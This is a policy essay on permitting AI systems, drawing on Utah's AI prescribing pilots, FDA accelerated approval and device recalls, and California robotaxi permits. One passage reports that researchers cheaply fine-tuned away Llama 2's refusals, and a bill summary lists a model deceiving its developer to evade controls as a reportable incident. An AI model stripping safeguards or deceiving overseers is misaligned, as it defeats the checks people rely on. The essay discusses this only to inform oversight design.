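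### What win rates can and can't show

An 80% win rate for agencies on appeal does not necessarily mean that most environmental lawsuits are a waste of time. Legal Planet's *Collecting useful data on NEPA* argues that appeals are an unusual sample, and that a settlement without a published opinion may be a success for the people who sued. An agency that knows it has made a serious mistake has good reason to settle, so judges are left to decide the cases it expects to win.

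The results for 2025 show the same difficulty. *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, by Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, reports that appeals courts issued 32 substantive NEPA decisions that year. Agencies won 22 outright, lost three and had mixed results in six. Their win rate was about 70%, or roughly 80% if the mixed results count as wins. That is no better than before, though one might expect a higher rate if *Seven County* made lawsuits harder to win. Some of these decisions came before the Supreme Court issued that ruling. Over time, opponents may also stop bringing cases they now expect to lose, so a stricter rule could greatly reduce the number of lawsuits without changing the win rate.

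The right to object may have its largest effect on permits that nobody challenges. Suppose an agency issues 100 permits a year, and the threat of a challenge leads its staff to find and fix ten serious errors before they sign. Objectors challenge two of the permits and lose both times. The court records would show a success rate of zero, although the right to object prevented ten errors. The records would look the same if the staff had fixed nothing and instead added 200 pages to every file to protect themselves.

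There is some evidence for both effects. The chief judge's letter describes the first. For the second, impact statements that took longer to prepare were less likely to end up in court, which gives agencies a reason to keep adding to them. The extra time may also have improved the projects themselves. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare accidents or injuries under permits that were open to challenge with those under similar permits that weren't. Breakthrough's counts and the EPA's database record only what happened after someone objected.

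### Who could object to an AI permit

A reactor mainly affects the people who live near it, whereas a general-purpose AI model affects almost everyone a little. The people the model harms most might be patients at a hospital that criminals attack with its help, and nobody can identify them in advance. To sue in federal court, an objector has to show that the permit causes them an actual or imminent injury that a ruling would remedy. A general fear of catastrophe would probably not be enough.

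A rival company would find it much easier than most members of the public to prove an injury, because courts often accept lost sales as one. A permit law that relied on the ordinary rules of standing could therefore exclude most of the public but admit the objectors with the strongest reason to abuse the process. Courts can turn away someone whose interests are unrelated to a statute's purpose, but a rival company could plausibly claim an interest in safety.

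Competitors would have a strong incentive to object. Suppose a new model is likely to take $100 million a month in sales from a competitor, and an objection costs $1 million to prepare. The objection pays for itself if it has more than a 1% chance of causing a month's delay. Experience with generic drugs suggests that a deadline for answering objections won't deter competitors from filing them. Denying objectors an automatic stay would do more, because they would have to convince someone that the danger was real before they gained any time. The law could also limit objectors to points they raised in comments and let the agency dismiss a baseless objection within days.

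Whether an objection suspends a permit should depend on how the developer releases the model. If the model runs only on the developer's own servers, the agency can allow sales while it considers the objection. Nobody can recall published weights, so the agency should take objections to an open-weight model during a short, fixed period before publication, and the permit should take effect only after the agency has ruled on them. Rivals could use this process to cause delay, but everyone would know the limit in advance.

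Congress could avoid some of the problems with standing by letting anyone petition the agency, as it did for air pollution permits. The constitutional requirements for standing apply to courts, not agencies, although a petitioner who lost would still have to meet them to sue. Petitioners would also need a public record to work from, but much of the file on a dangerous model would be secret.

Named objectors could deal with that problem, because the agency could clear a few offices in advance to read the full file. Sweden had a position of this kind. EU law lets member states challenge a Commission decision without showing that it affects them individually, which most private objectors have to do. In the United States, state attorneys general are the closest equivalent. They already sue for their states' residents, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have let them receive incident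 reports. Local governments sometimes do similar work, as Harris County does with air permits and San Francisco did when it protested robotaxi permits. But attorneys general are mostly elected politicians, and some would object to a model because of the company or the president behind it.

Other federal agencies have more of the necessary expertise. The Department of Energy knows about nuclear weapons, and the Department of Health and Human Services knows about pathogens, so each could object to a permit that neglected its subject. But they answer to the same president as the agency that issues the permit, so they may well stay silent if the White House wants a model released.

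A public advocate would be an office whose only job is to argue against weak applications. Many US states already fund a consumer advocate to represent households when an electricity company asks to raise its prices. An AI advocate could hire its own testers, read the confidential file and receive tips from people inside AI labs. It would need a budget independent of the permit agency and a director whom the president can't easily dismiss, though the Supreme Court has become less willing to allow such protection. A single office can miss things or grow too friendly with the companies it regularly deals with.

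No study has compared limiting objections to named parties with letting anyone object, so the choice has to rest on these incentives. A reasonable design would give attorneys general, expert agencies and a public advocate the right to demand a hearing and ask for a stay. Everyone else could file a short petition about a specific fault but could not get a stay, and the agency would have to answer in writing by a fixed date. The public advocate could then take up any petition that looked serious and check it against the secret part of the file. Developers would also need their own right to appeal, since they currently have only weak means of contesting a federal designation.

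## Staged approvals, conditions and changes after approval

A staged permit allows a limited release and sets in advance the evidence the agency will need before allowing a wider one. The agency can stop the release if the results are bad. This review is planned from the start, whereas an objection can correct a permit after it is issued only if an outsider notices the mistake. Because the agency makes part of its decision while people are already using the system, it can learn things that were not in the application, but some users are exposed to risks before the agency knows about them.

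### How a permit widens in steps

The agency can limit how many people use the first release, who they are, or what the system may do. An AI agent might start with a thousand customers, or only with hospitals the developer has vetted, or without the ability to make payments. The permit should state which results would justify the next step, such as a rate of serious errors below a set maximum. If the agency sets the targets only after the results are in, a developer with paying customers will argue that the results are good enough, whatever they are.

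Some conditions, such as keeping logs or reporting serious incidents within a day, apply at every stage. If something goes wrong, the agency can suspend the permit while it investigates, or revoke it. An expiry date ends the permit without anyone having to prove fault.

A little arithmetic shows what staging depends on. Suppose a share f of all the system's eventual use takes place in the first stage, and q is the chance that monitoring reveals a dangerous system before the agency widens the permit. If harm grows in proportion to use, the share of the harm that remains is

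f + (1 − f) × (1 − q)

If 1% of use falls in the first stage and monitoring has a 60% chance of revealing the danger, 41% of the expected harm remains. If monitoring reveals nothing, all of the harm still occurs, only later. A small first stage therefore helps little without good monitoring and an agency that acts on the results.

Early stages are also unlikely to reveal rare harms. When no serious harm occurs in n independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. That is 3% after 100 users without serious harm, and 0.6% after 500. Such limits may be acceptable for a skin cream, but no realistic trial could rule out a one-in-a-million catastrophe.

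Harm doesn't always grow with the number of users. Limiting a medical app to 100 patients limits how many people it can hurt, but a single user who gets help building a biological weapon could kill thousands. To prevent misuse, an agency should care more about who the first users are than how many there are.

A permit does not always end on its expiry date. Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, if the holder of a permit for a continuing activity applies for renewal on time, the permit stays in force until the agency decides. This protects permit holders from slow officials, but it also lets an AI system stay in use without new evidence while the renewal is pending. A legislature that wants a permit to lapse when the evidence is missing has to write that into the permit law.

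### Utah's prescribing pilots

In October 2026, Utah allowed an AI from Nolla Health to write initial acne prescriptions under physician oversight, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI can prescribe only low-risk treatments that patients put on their skin. It must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

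This works much like a staged permit, but legally it is a temporary exemption from state rules, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) says that the exemption is not an approval of the product. The table combines the company's description in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) with the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

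| Patients | What physicians review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before it goes out | 4 weeks |
| Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| Later patients | A sample of at least 10% each month, plus every side effect and every case the AI refers to a physician | – |

For the last stage, ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes weekly checks of a sample, while the state and the company both describe monthly checks. A 10% sample will usually miss a single bad prescription, but it is fairly good at catching a repeated mistake. If the AI makes the same mistake 20 times, the sample has about an 88% chance of including at least one instance.

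To move to the next stage, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. After a severe adverse event, data breach or critical failure, the company must tell the state within 24 hours, and physicians go back to reviewing every prescription. This design is useful because it gives officials an option between ignoring a problem and closing the service. A regulator will probably be more willing to tighten supervision for a month than to revoke the permit for a service that patients rely on.

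Nolla's pilot is too new to have produced much evidence, but an older one shows how the stages work in practice. In that pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians were to check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Seven months in, physicians were still checking every renewal, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported.

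In the first five months, Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. A second physician reviewed each disagreement, and in 97% of cases at least one physician thought the renewal appropriate. Doctronic would meet the standard set for Nolla only if the 97% figure were used. Regulators who put a numerical target in a permit therefore need to specify how to calculate the number.

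Even a well-defined agreement rate is a limited measure, because physicians disagree with one another. According to slides from the State of Utah, reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed among themselves, which suggests that a fixed target of 95% could be too strict for some tasks. But agreement doesn't establish that patients did well, since the AI and the physicians could make the same mistakes. Doctronic's own physicians also supplied the early figures, although the state has begun an independent review.

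About three months after launch, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its page on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who attacked the system had found potential weaknesses. The office had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later stages. Checking safety first is sensible, but if a pilot stays in its first stage, the office won't find out whether the product is worth having.

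In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, complaining that they had heard about it only after it was live. The state refused because physicians were still reviewing every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The state later set up a working group with the board, which now comments on proposals before the state signs an agreement.

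The state has since tightened the pilot. Originally, all of Doctronic's drugs could advance together after 250 prescriptions, but now each group of drugs needs 250 of its own. Officials also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. This shows that they will change a pilot's conditions, but they have not yet shown that they will end one. The office must both protect the public and foster innovation, and closing a prominent pilot could make its own programme look like a failure.

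On paper, the office can cancel an agreement at any time and for any reason, and the company has no property right in it. An agreement lasts at most 12 months and can be extended twice, by 12 months each time. Participants must report monthly. Under its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the office also expects them to publish the date of each advance, the results that justified it, and how often human reviewers disagreed with the AI.

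State officials can waive only state rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot raises the question of whether the software is a medical device that needed the FDA's permission first.

### Promised studies that arrive late

Since 1992, the FDA's accelerated approval programme has let companies sell drugs for serious diseases before all the evidence is in. A drug can qualify by improving an indirect measure, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients live longer or feel better.

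Many of these trials run late. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department examined 278 accelerated approvals and found that 104 still had incomplete confirmatory trials. Of those 104, 35 (34%) had at least one trial past its original completion date, one by nearly 12 years. Many of the other 69 were recent approvals whose trials were not yet due. The 35 exclude approvals whose trials were finished late, so the figure understates how often companies missed their dates.

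Some drugs also turn out not to have the benefit the FDA hoped for. Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff (*JAMA*, 2024) studied 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, the FDA had converted 63% to regular approval, 22% had been withdrawn, and 15% were unresolved. Only 43% had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life in a confirmatory trial, so the FDA must have converted some of the others based on another indirect measure.

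Withdrawing an approval can take years, even after a trial shows that the product doesn't work. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in February 2011. In 2019 a large trial found that it didn't work. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing the approval in October 2020, but the manufacturer contested the proposal, and the drug stayed on sale until the approval ended in April 2023, more than three years after the trial result.

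In December 2022 Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, and gave it a faster withdrawal procedure. Both changes would suit AI permits. An agency could require a developer to have its monitoring system running and its outside testers under contract before the first users arrive. If the permit ended by default when the evidence was missing, the developer would have to justify continuing, and officials could avoid a fight like the one over Makena. But an agency under pressure from users could still keep granting extensions, so the law should limit their number.

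The comparison between drugs and AI has limits. Patients with a fatal disease may reasonably accept a drug that has only a fair chance of working, and a strict rule would have kept some good cancer drugs from them for years. The case for taking that chance is weaker when the people who bear the risk aren't the ones who benefit, as when an AI model helps criminals attack a hospital.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

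Recalls provide some direct evidence about AI products that reached the market with little testing. The FDA clears nearly all AI-enabled medical devices through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is similar to one already on sale. The route doesn't require a study that follows patients forward in time. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records up to November 2024.

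They found that 60 devices (6.3%) had been recalled a total of 182 times, mostly for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for all 510(k) devices. Timing could explain part of this, because a device that the FDA cleared in 2024 had no chance to be recalled in its third year. Lee and colleagues' survival estimates, which allow for that, show that 3.4% of devices had a first recall in their first year, compared with about 1.5% a year over the next two years and under 1% a year over the two after that. This supports monitoring devices most closely at the start.

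Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of company, the medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020. Validation means testing on either past patient data or new patients. The link is plausible because such testing is meant to find the diagnostic errors that caused most of the recalls, but it may be weaker than this estimate. In a study that followed a similar set of 903 devices over time, the association with missing clinical studies was smaller, and the margin of error included no association.

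Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early. Or their devices may be in more hospitals, where more people can notice a fault. The analysis did not adjust for how widely hospitals used each device, which could also distort the result for validation. Recalls are an imperfect measure of harm, since a company that looks hard for faults will recall more products than one that doesn't.

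Lee and colleagues propose either requiring studies on new patients before clearance or issuing clearances that lapse unless confirmatory data arrive. The lapse seems essential to the second option, given the experience with accelerated approval. Recalls can also take a long time to resolve. At the end of the study, 59% were still unresolved, including 20 that had been open for more than three years.

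### Models that nobody can recall

Staged approval works only if the agency can still narrow or stop a release after learning of a problem. It can't do this once a model's weights are published, because nobody can take back the copies. In the formula above, f is then effectively 1.

The conditions on the permit also fail. A developer can promise that a model will refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish did this to the largest Llama 2 chat model, one of the leading open-weight models of the time, for less than $200.

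OpenAI released the weights of its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019. It started with a small version, released larger ones over nine months while it watched for misuse, and published the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Each release was still permanent, and this approach only works if misuse of a smaller model is a good guide to misuse of a larger one. That is doubtful when the danger comes from an ability that only the larger model has.

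A better option is to complete all the stages before the developer publishes the model's weights. The developer would first run the model on its own servers, with monitoring, and the agency would decide separately whether to allow publication. During the hosted stage, testers should be able to retrain the model and remove its safeguards, since outsiders will do so after publication. Ordinary hosted use would provide little evidence of how dangerous the model is without those safeguards. The agency would then have to make the final decision on the evidence available at the time, much as it would for any one-time approval.

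Theft has the same effect as publication, so even a permit for hosted use should include conditions on how the developer protects the weights.

### When a changed system needs new permission

A permit covers the system that the agency reviewed, but AI developers update their products often. Requiring a new permit for every update would lead developers to delay fixes and would give the agency more applications than it could handle. Without any such requirement, a developer could get a permit for a weak model and then replace it with a strong one. The law therefore has to define which updates are substantial modifications that require a new permit.

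Under the EU's AI Act, a change to a high-risk system is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The provider must then repeat the assessment. A system that keeps learning after sale doesn't need a new assessment for changes that the provider specified in advance.

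Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third as much computing power as training the original did. This threshold is easy to check but a poor guide to danger. Removing the refusals from Llama 2 took a tiny fraction of its training compute. A developer can also make a model much more capable without retraining it, by giving it new tools or more time to work on each problem.

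The FDA has gone furthest in approving changes in advance. A company normally needs a new submission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, but under a predetermined change control plan it can make specified changes without one. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). FDA staff review the plan as part of the original application. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025.

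Suppose a company sells software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanner brands, provided the new version finds at least as many collapsed lungs in a fixed set of test images and raises no more false alarms. If a version fails, the company can't release it under the plan. Adding lung cancer detection would fall outside the plan and need a new submission. The guidance includes a flowchart for deciding such cases (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

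This reduces the days of delay in the break-even calculation. Because it keeps the test, it gives up little safety if the plan's tests are good. There isn't yet much evidence on whether they are. The recall data end in November 2024, just before the first final guidance.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act treats changes more lightly. A developer that substantially modifies a frontier model must publish a new transparency report on its abilities, intended uses and risks before or when it deploys the new version, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. The developer can deploy without waiting for anyone to read the report. A Commerce Department official would have 180 days to write the criteria for a substantial modification. The continuous outside assessments of very large developers could catch a dangerous update, but usually after its release.

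The bill relies more on incident reports and emergency orders afterwards. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents, including theft of the weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Before issuing an emergency order, the government would normally have to warn the developer and allow time to fix the problem, unless the risk was too urgent. Breaking such an order could cost the developer up to $10 million per violation per day.

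A change control plan for a frontier model would be harder to write than one for X-ray software, because a new training run can produce abilities that nobody planned. The plan could still cover routine updates and leave other changes to the agency. One possible division follows.

| Change | What the permit could require |
|---|---|
| Urgent security fix or stricter filter | Make it at once and report it afterwards |
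| Retraining within the limits of the plan | Run the agreed tests, keep the results, and release only if the model passes |
| New tools, new types of user, or longer unsupervised work | Amended permit, with review of the affected tests |
| New large training run, or a dangerous ability above the agreed limit | New permit |
| Publication of the weights | New permit, even if the model hasn't changed |

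The plan should compare each update with the version the agency reviewed, not with the previous update. Otherwise small losses can add up. If each update may let through one more attack per hundred than the last, ten updates could let through ten more per hundred.

Developers will classify most changes themselves, and they save time and money by calling a change routine. To check their classifications, an agency can require a dated log of every change, with the test results and a digital fingerprint of each version, and rerun the tests on a few versions picked at random. A developer that misclassified a change could lose the right to use its plan and have to apply for each update separately until it has a clean record again.

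## Driverless-car permits

Driverless taxis probably have the most complete public permit record of any AI product. In California, within about five years, companies have filed applications, cities have protested, and regulators have approved, restricted and suspended services. Cruise and Waymo won approval under the same rules on the same day in August 2023. Cruise lost its permit within three months. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that Waymo now provides more than half a million rides a week.

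### California's two permits

In California, a robotaxi company needs permission from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the company's cars may drive on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also regulates limousines, then decides whether the company may carry paying passengers.

The DMV rewrote its rules in April 2026, so the steps below are stricter than those Cruise and Waymo first went through. A manufacturer must test its cars with a human at the wheel, then without one, before applying to deploy them. Testing must total at least 100,000 miles for a light vehicle, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The application must describe a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the cars are safe enough. The application also includes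 records of crashes, hard braking and cars that got stuck. The fee is $3,275, which wouldn't pay for many hours of expert review.

California DMV's *Order to Adopt* gives the department 30 business days to say whether an application is incomplete. After accepting it, the department has another 30 business days to list any deficiencies. The rules themselves set no deadline for the final decision, but an application the DMV has sent back lapses a year after it was first filed. Before approving cars without a driver, the DMV must notify the public and then wait at least 30 days. The public has no right to protest at this stage, and only the manufacturer can ask for a hearing.

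A California DMV permit has no expiry date. The company needs an amended permit, normally after 25,000 more test miles, before it changes any of seven things: the level of automation, types of road, top speed, area, excluded conditions such as bad weather, vehicle model, or operating hours. New driving software is not on the list, so the company can largely change how its cars drive without a new application for every update.

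To carry passengers, the company then sends the CPUC a passenger safety plan, which covers things such as how it helps riders, handles complaints, and protects riders from hostile people. The commissioners vote on a company's first application, and staff decide most later changes. Anyone may protest within 20 days, but only on limited grounds, such as a material error in the application or a breach of the law. According to the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), a protest can't reopen a policy the commission has already settled.

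The table gives the CPUC's processing times, calculated from that letter and from CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*.

| Application | Filed | Approved | Days | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, first permit | 5 November 2021 | 2 June 2022 | 209 | Commissioners |
| Waymo, first permit | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 241 | Commissioners |
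| Cruise, expansion | 16 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 237 | Commissioners |
| Waymo, Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 42 | Staff |
| Waymo, San José and nearby areas | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 | Staff |
| Waymo, wider area and new vehicle | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 198 | Staff |

Opponents of Waymo's 2024 expansion asked the commissioners to overturn the staff's approval. The approval stayed in force for the 111 days before the commissioners upheld it, so this objection didn't delay Waymo.

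The 2026 application took longer. In February the CPUC listed 27 June as the last day for a decision. In May its staff asked Waymo for more information about unaccompanied children and about protecting riders during major disruptions. They approved the application seven weeks after the June date, though the extra filing may have restarted the review period. The DMV had approved the same expansion in November 2025, almost nine months before the CPUC did, but Waymo did not file with the CPUC until ten weeks after the DMV's approval. The two agencies examine mostly different questions, so they could probably do much of their review at the same time.

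### San Francisco's protests and the August 2023 vote

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was the first company to apply. San Francisco's transport agencies, fire department and disability office sent comments on the draft decision in May 2022 (SFMTA (2022)). The CPUC approved a limited night-time service in June. In December Cruise asked to charge for rides throughout the city at all hours.

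San Francisco protested because driverless cars had blocked public transport, run over fire hoses and entered emergency scenes. By 7 August 2023 the city had counted more than 50 cases of them obstructing firefighters and other emergency workers. Without a similar count for human drivers, this figure can't show that driverless cars were worse per mile. But the cars often didn't move when a firefighter shouted, as a human driver normally would.

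The CPUC's draft decision approved the expansion without conditions to address these problems. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, objected that the draft was based only on Cruise having submitted a complete and seemingly reasonable safety plan. If SFMTA is right, the commission was doing little more than a completeness review when it should have been judging the merits. The commission's reason was that its 2020 rules listed what a company had to submit, and Cruise had submitted it.

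On 10 August 2023 the commissioners voted 3–1 to let both Cruise and Waymo collect fares. Both companies could already offer free rides throughout the city at any hour, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). A refusal would therefore have left the cars on the streets but given the companies less reason to add more.

Six days later, the city asked the commission to stay Cruise's approval (SFMTA 2023). It filed a similar motion against Waymo, and in September it applied for a rehearing of both decisions. Meanwhile, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine that was answering an emergency call. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet during an investigation, and the company agreed. The commission had not ruled on the city's requests when the more serious crash happened in October.

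### The crash and what Cruise withheld

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman in a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over, so the car moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

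Cruise met with the DMV the next day. The DMV later said that Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop, and that another agency had told it about the dragging. Cruise replied that it had played the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise found that staff had tried to show the whole recording, but that a poor internet connection had probably interfered. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. The company also left it out of a written report to federal regulators, and in November 2024 it admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

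The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The CPUC's permission lapses automatically during a DMV suspension. The CPUC also stayed its August approval in November, but by then the cars were off the road. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

### What the protests foresaw, and what more time would have found

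San Francisco correctly predicted that Cruise's cars would keep interfering with emergency services, and that the CPUC would struggle to deal with this without data and conditions. It did not predict that a car would drive on with a person underneath it, or that the company would leave this out of its account to regulators. The crash doesn't show that the protests were right about everything, and the city had a good case for conditions even without the crash.

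A longer review would probably not have found the software fault. When Cruise recalled its cars that November, it estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Another million miles of driving would therefore have had only about a 1–10% chance of revealing the fault, through a collision that put someone at risk of serious injury.

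A specific test could have worked much better. Engineers could have simulated another vehicle throwing a pedestrian in front of the car, or placed a dummy under a car on a closed track, and watched what the car did next. Reviewers might not have thought of that exact sequence, but asking what the car does after hitting someone seems fairly obvious. The protest and the eight-month review added to Δd in the break-even test, but their Δs for this fault was close to zero.

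The division of work between the agencies also weakened the protests. The CPUC hears protests but leaves road safety to the DMV, which has no protest stage. The same problem arose in 2026, when San Diego's public transport agency protested that stalled Waymo cars could block its trolley tracks, citing a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. The transport agency and its taxi committee also complained about lost taxi business and the lack of local control. CPUC staff ruled that none of these was a valid ground for protest and that safety was a matter for the DMV.

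The San Diego protest may still have had some effect, because CPUC staff later asked Waymo how it would protect riders during operational disruptions. The CPUC letter doesn't connect the two, so staff may have planned to ask anyway. A permit law could avoid this uncertainty by requiring the agency that receives a safety objection to pass it to the agency with the power to act, which would have to answer it.

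Some of San Francisco's concerns later became general rules. The CPUC adopted new reporting requirements in November 2024. Since July 2026, companies that deploy driverless cars must certify that staff answer an emergency hotline within 30 seconds. When an emergency official sends an electronic order to avoid an area, the company must direct its fleet away within two minutes. Police can also send the manufacturer a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. General rules make sense for problems that every operator shares, but these took one to three years, and the CPUC could have put temporary conditions in Cruise's permit in the meantime.

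### Waymo under the same procedure

The CPUC approved Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, for much the same reasons it approved Cruise. Waymo's application was complete, and its safety plan "reasonably addresses its proposed service", according to the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023). The procedure did not distinguish Cruise, which lost its permit within months, from Waymo, which has since built up a good safety record.

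By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. Waymo says they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers would have had, 95% fewer causing serious injury or death, and 93% fewer injuring pedestrians. These figures depend on how well the company matched human driving to the streets and conditions its cars face, but moderate errors in the matching would probably not reverse differences this large.

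Nobody could have established this before the permit. US road crashes kill a little over one person per 100 million miles driven. By the 3/n rule from the previous section, a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no worse. California's minimum of 100,000 test miles is 0.04% of that distance. Test driving can expose a clumsy or unreliable car, but measuring how often a fairly good one kills people requires wide use. If the CPUC had required such evidence before granting the permit, Waymo would have had great difficulty collecting it.

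Waymo's record on freeways is less reassuring. It began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. The following April, several cars drove into lanes closed for construction, and the company later recalled 3,871 vehicles over the problem, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. California restricted Waymo's freeway service in May. The company made changes to address this and began gradually restoring freeway rides in late July.

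On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active work zone on US Route 101 (Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026)). Six days later, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". The order covered only California, but Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets as well. Its cars still carry passengers on ordinary streets.

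The 2026 rules set out this kind of partial restriction in detail. The DMV can reduce the number of cars, the area or the hours, or require a person on board. If it acts immediately because of an imminent hazard, the company has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days. The restriction stays in force in the meantime. The company must submit data showing that it has fixed the fault to have the restriction lifted. The autumn incidents show that a fix can be hard to confirm, because Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones after the company had made corrections. The DMV could reasonably ask for a demonstration in staged work zones before it lifts the restriction again.

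California also lacks a clear procedure for restoring the CPUC's permission after a suspension. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a proposal by CPUC commissioner Matthew Baker, would let staff restore the permission once the DMV has restored its own permit and the company has shown that the cause is resolved. Cases that raise new legal questions or serious factual disputes could go to the commissioners. San Francisco's transport agency wanted staff to have this power only for services with a safety driver on board, and only where the suspension did not involve safety or misleading anyone. Union locals asked for public input and local agencies' approval. The city's position is easy to understand after Cruise's suspension, but a vote by commissioners would add months even after a minor fault.

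### Federal exemptions for cars without steering wheels

US carmakers normally self-certify that a new model meets federal safety standards, so a robotaxi built from an ordinary car needs no federal permit. But many of the standards assume a human driver. A company that leaves out required equipment, such as mirrors or brake pedals, generally has to petition the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for an exemption. The law requires the agency to invite public comment before it grants one. This type of exemption usually lasts two years and covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year.

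| Vehicle | Petition filed | Public comment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuro's delivery robot | October 2018 | March to May 2019 | Granted February 2020 |
| Cruise Origin, a passenger shuttle | February 2022 | From July 2022 | No decision; General Motors shelved the vehicle in July 2024 and later withdrew the petition |
| Zoox's robotaxi | August 2025 | 11 March to 10 April 2026 | Granted from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 |

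In June 2025 NHTSA announced a simpler process that would take months instead of years. Zoox, which Amazon owns, waited almost a year, compared with about 16 months for Nuro. That is a real improvement, since Nuro's small, slow vehicle carried no people and was probably easier to assess. Zoox waited about seven months before the public comment period opened, and that period lasted only 30 days.

Zoox's cars were already on the road by then. In April 2025 the government had extended a separate exemption programme, previously only for imported vehicles, to vehicles built in the United States. Zoox used it that August to cover its existing fleet for demonstrations, according to Particle.news' *NHTSA Grants Zoox First U.S. Exemption for Steering-Wheel-Free Robotaxis*. The 2026 decision lets the company expand from 105 demonstration vehicles to as many as 5,000 over two years and charge for rides.

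The exemption covered eight standards, including those for brakes, rear visibility, windows and crash protection (NHTSA, 2026). None of them covers how well the software drives, which matters more for most crashes. According to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026), NHTSA acknowledged in the ruling that its authority over autonomous vehicles is limited. The agency can still act on defects after release. ConsumerAffairs reports that Zoox remains under closer monitoring and recently recalled its software to improve how its cars respond to smoke.

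NHTSA is also rewriting the standards for mirrors, lights and controls, after which companies may no longer need individual exemptions. It has started work on standards for driving competence. If it finishes the equipment standards long before the competence standards, the federal comment stage could disappear before any federal test of driving ability replaces it.

### Local consent in Britain

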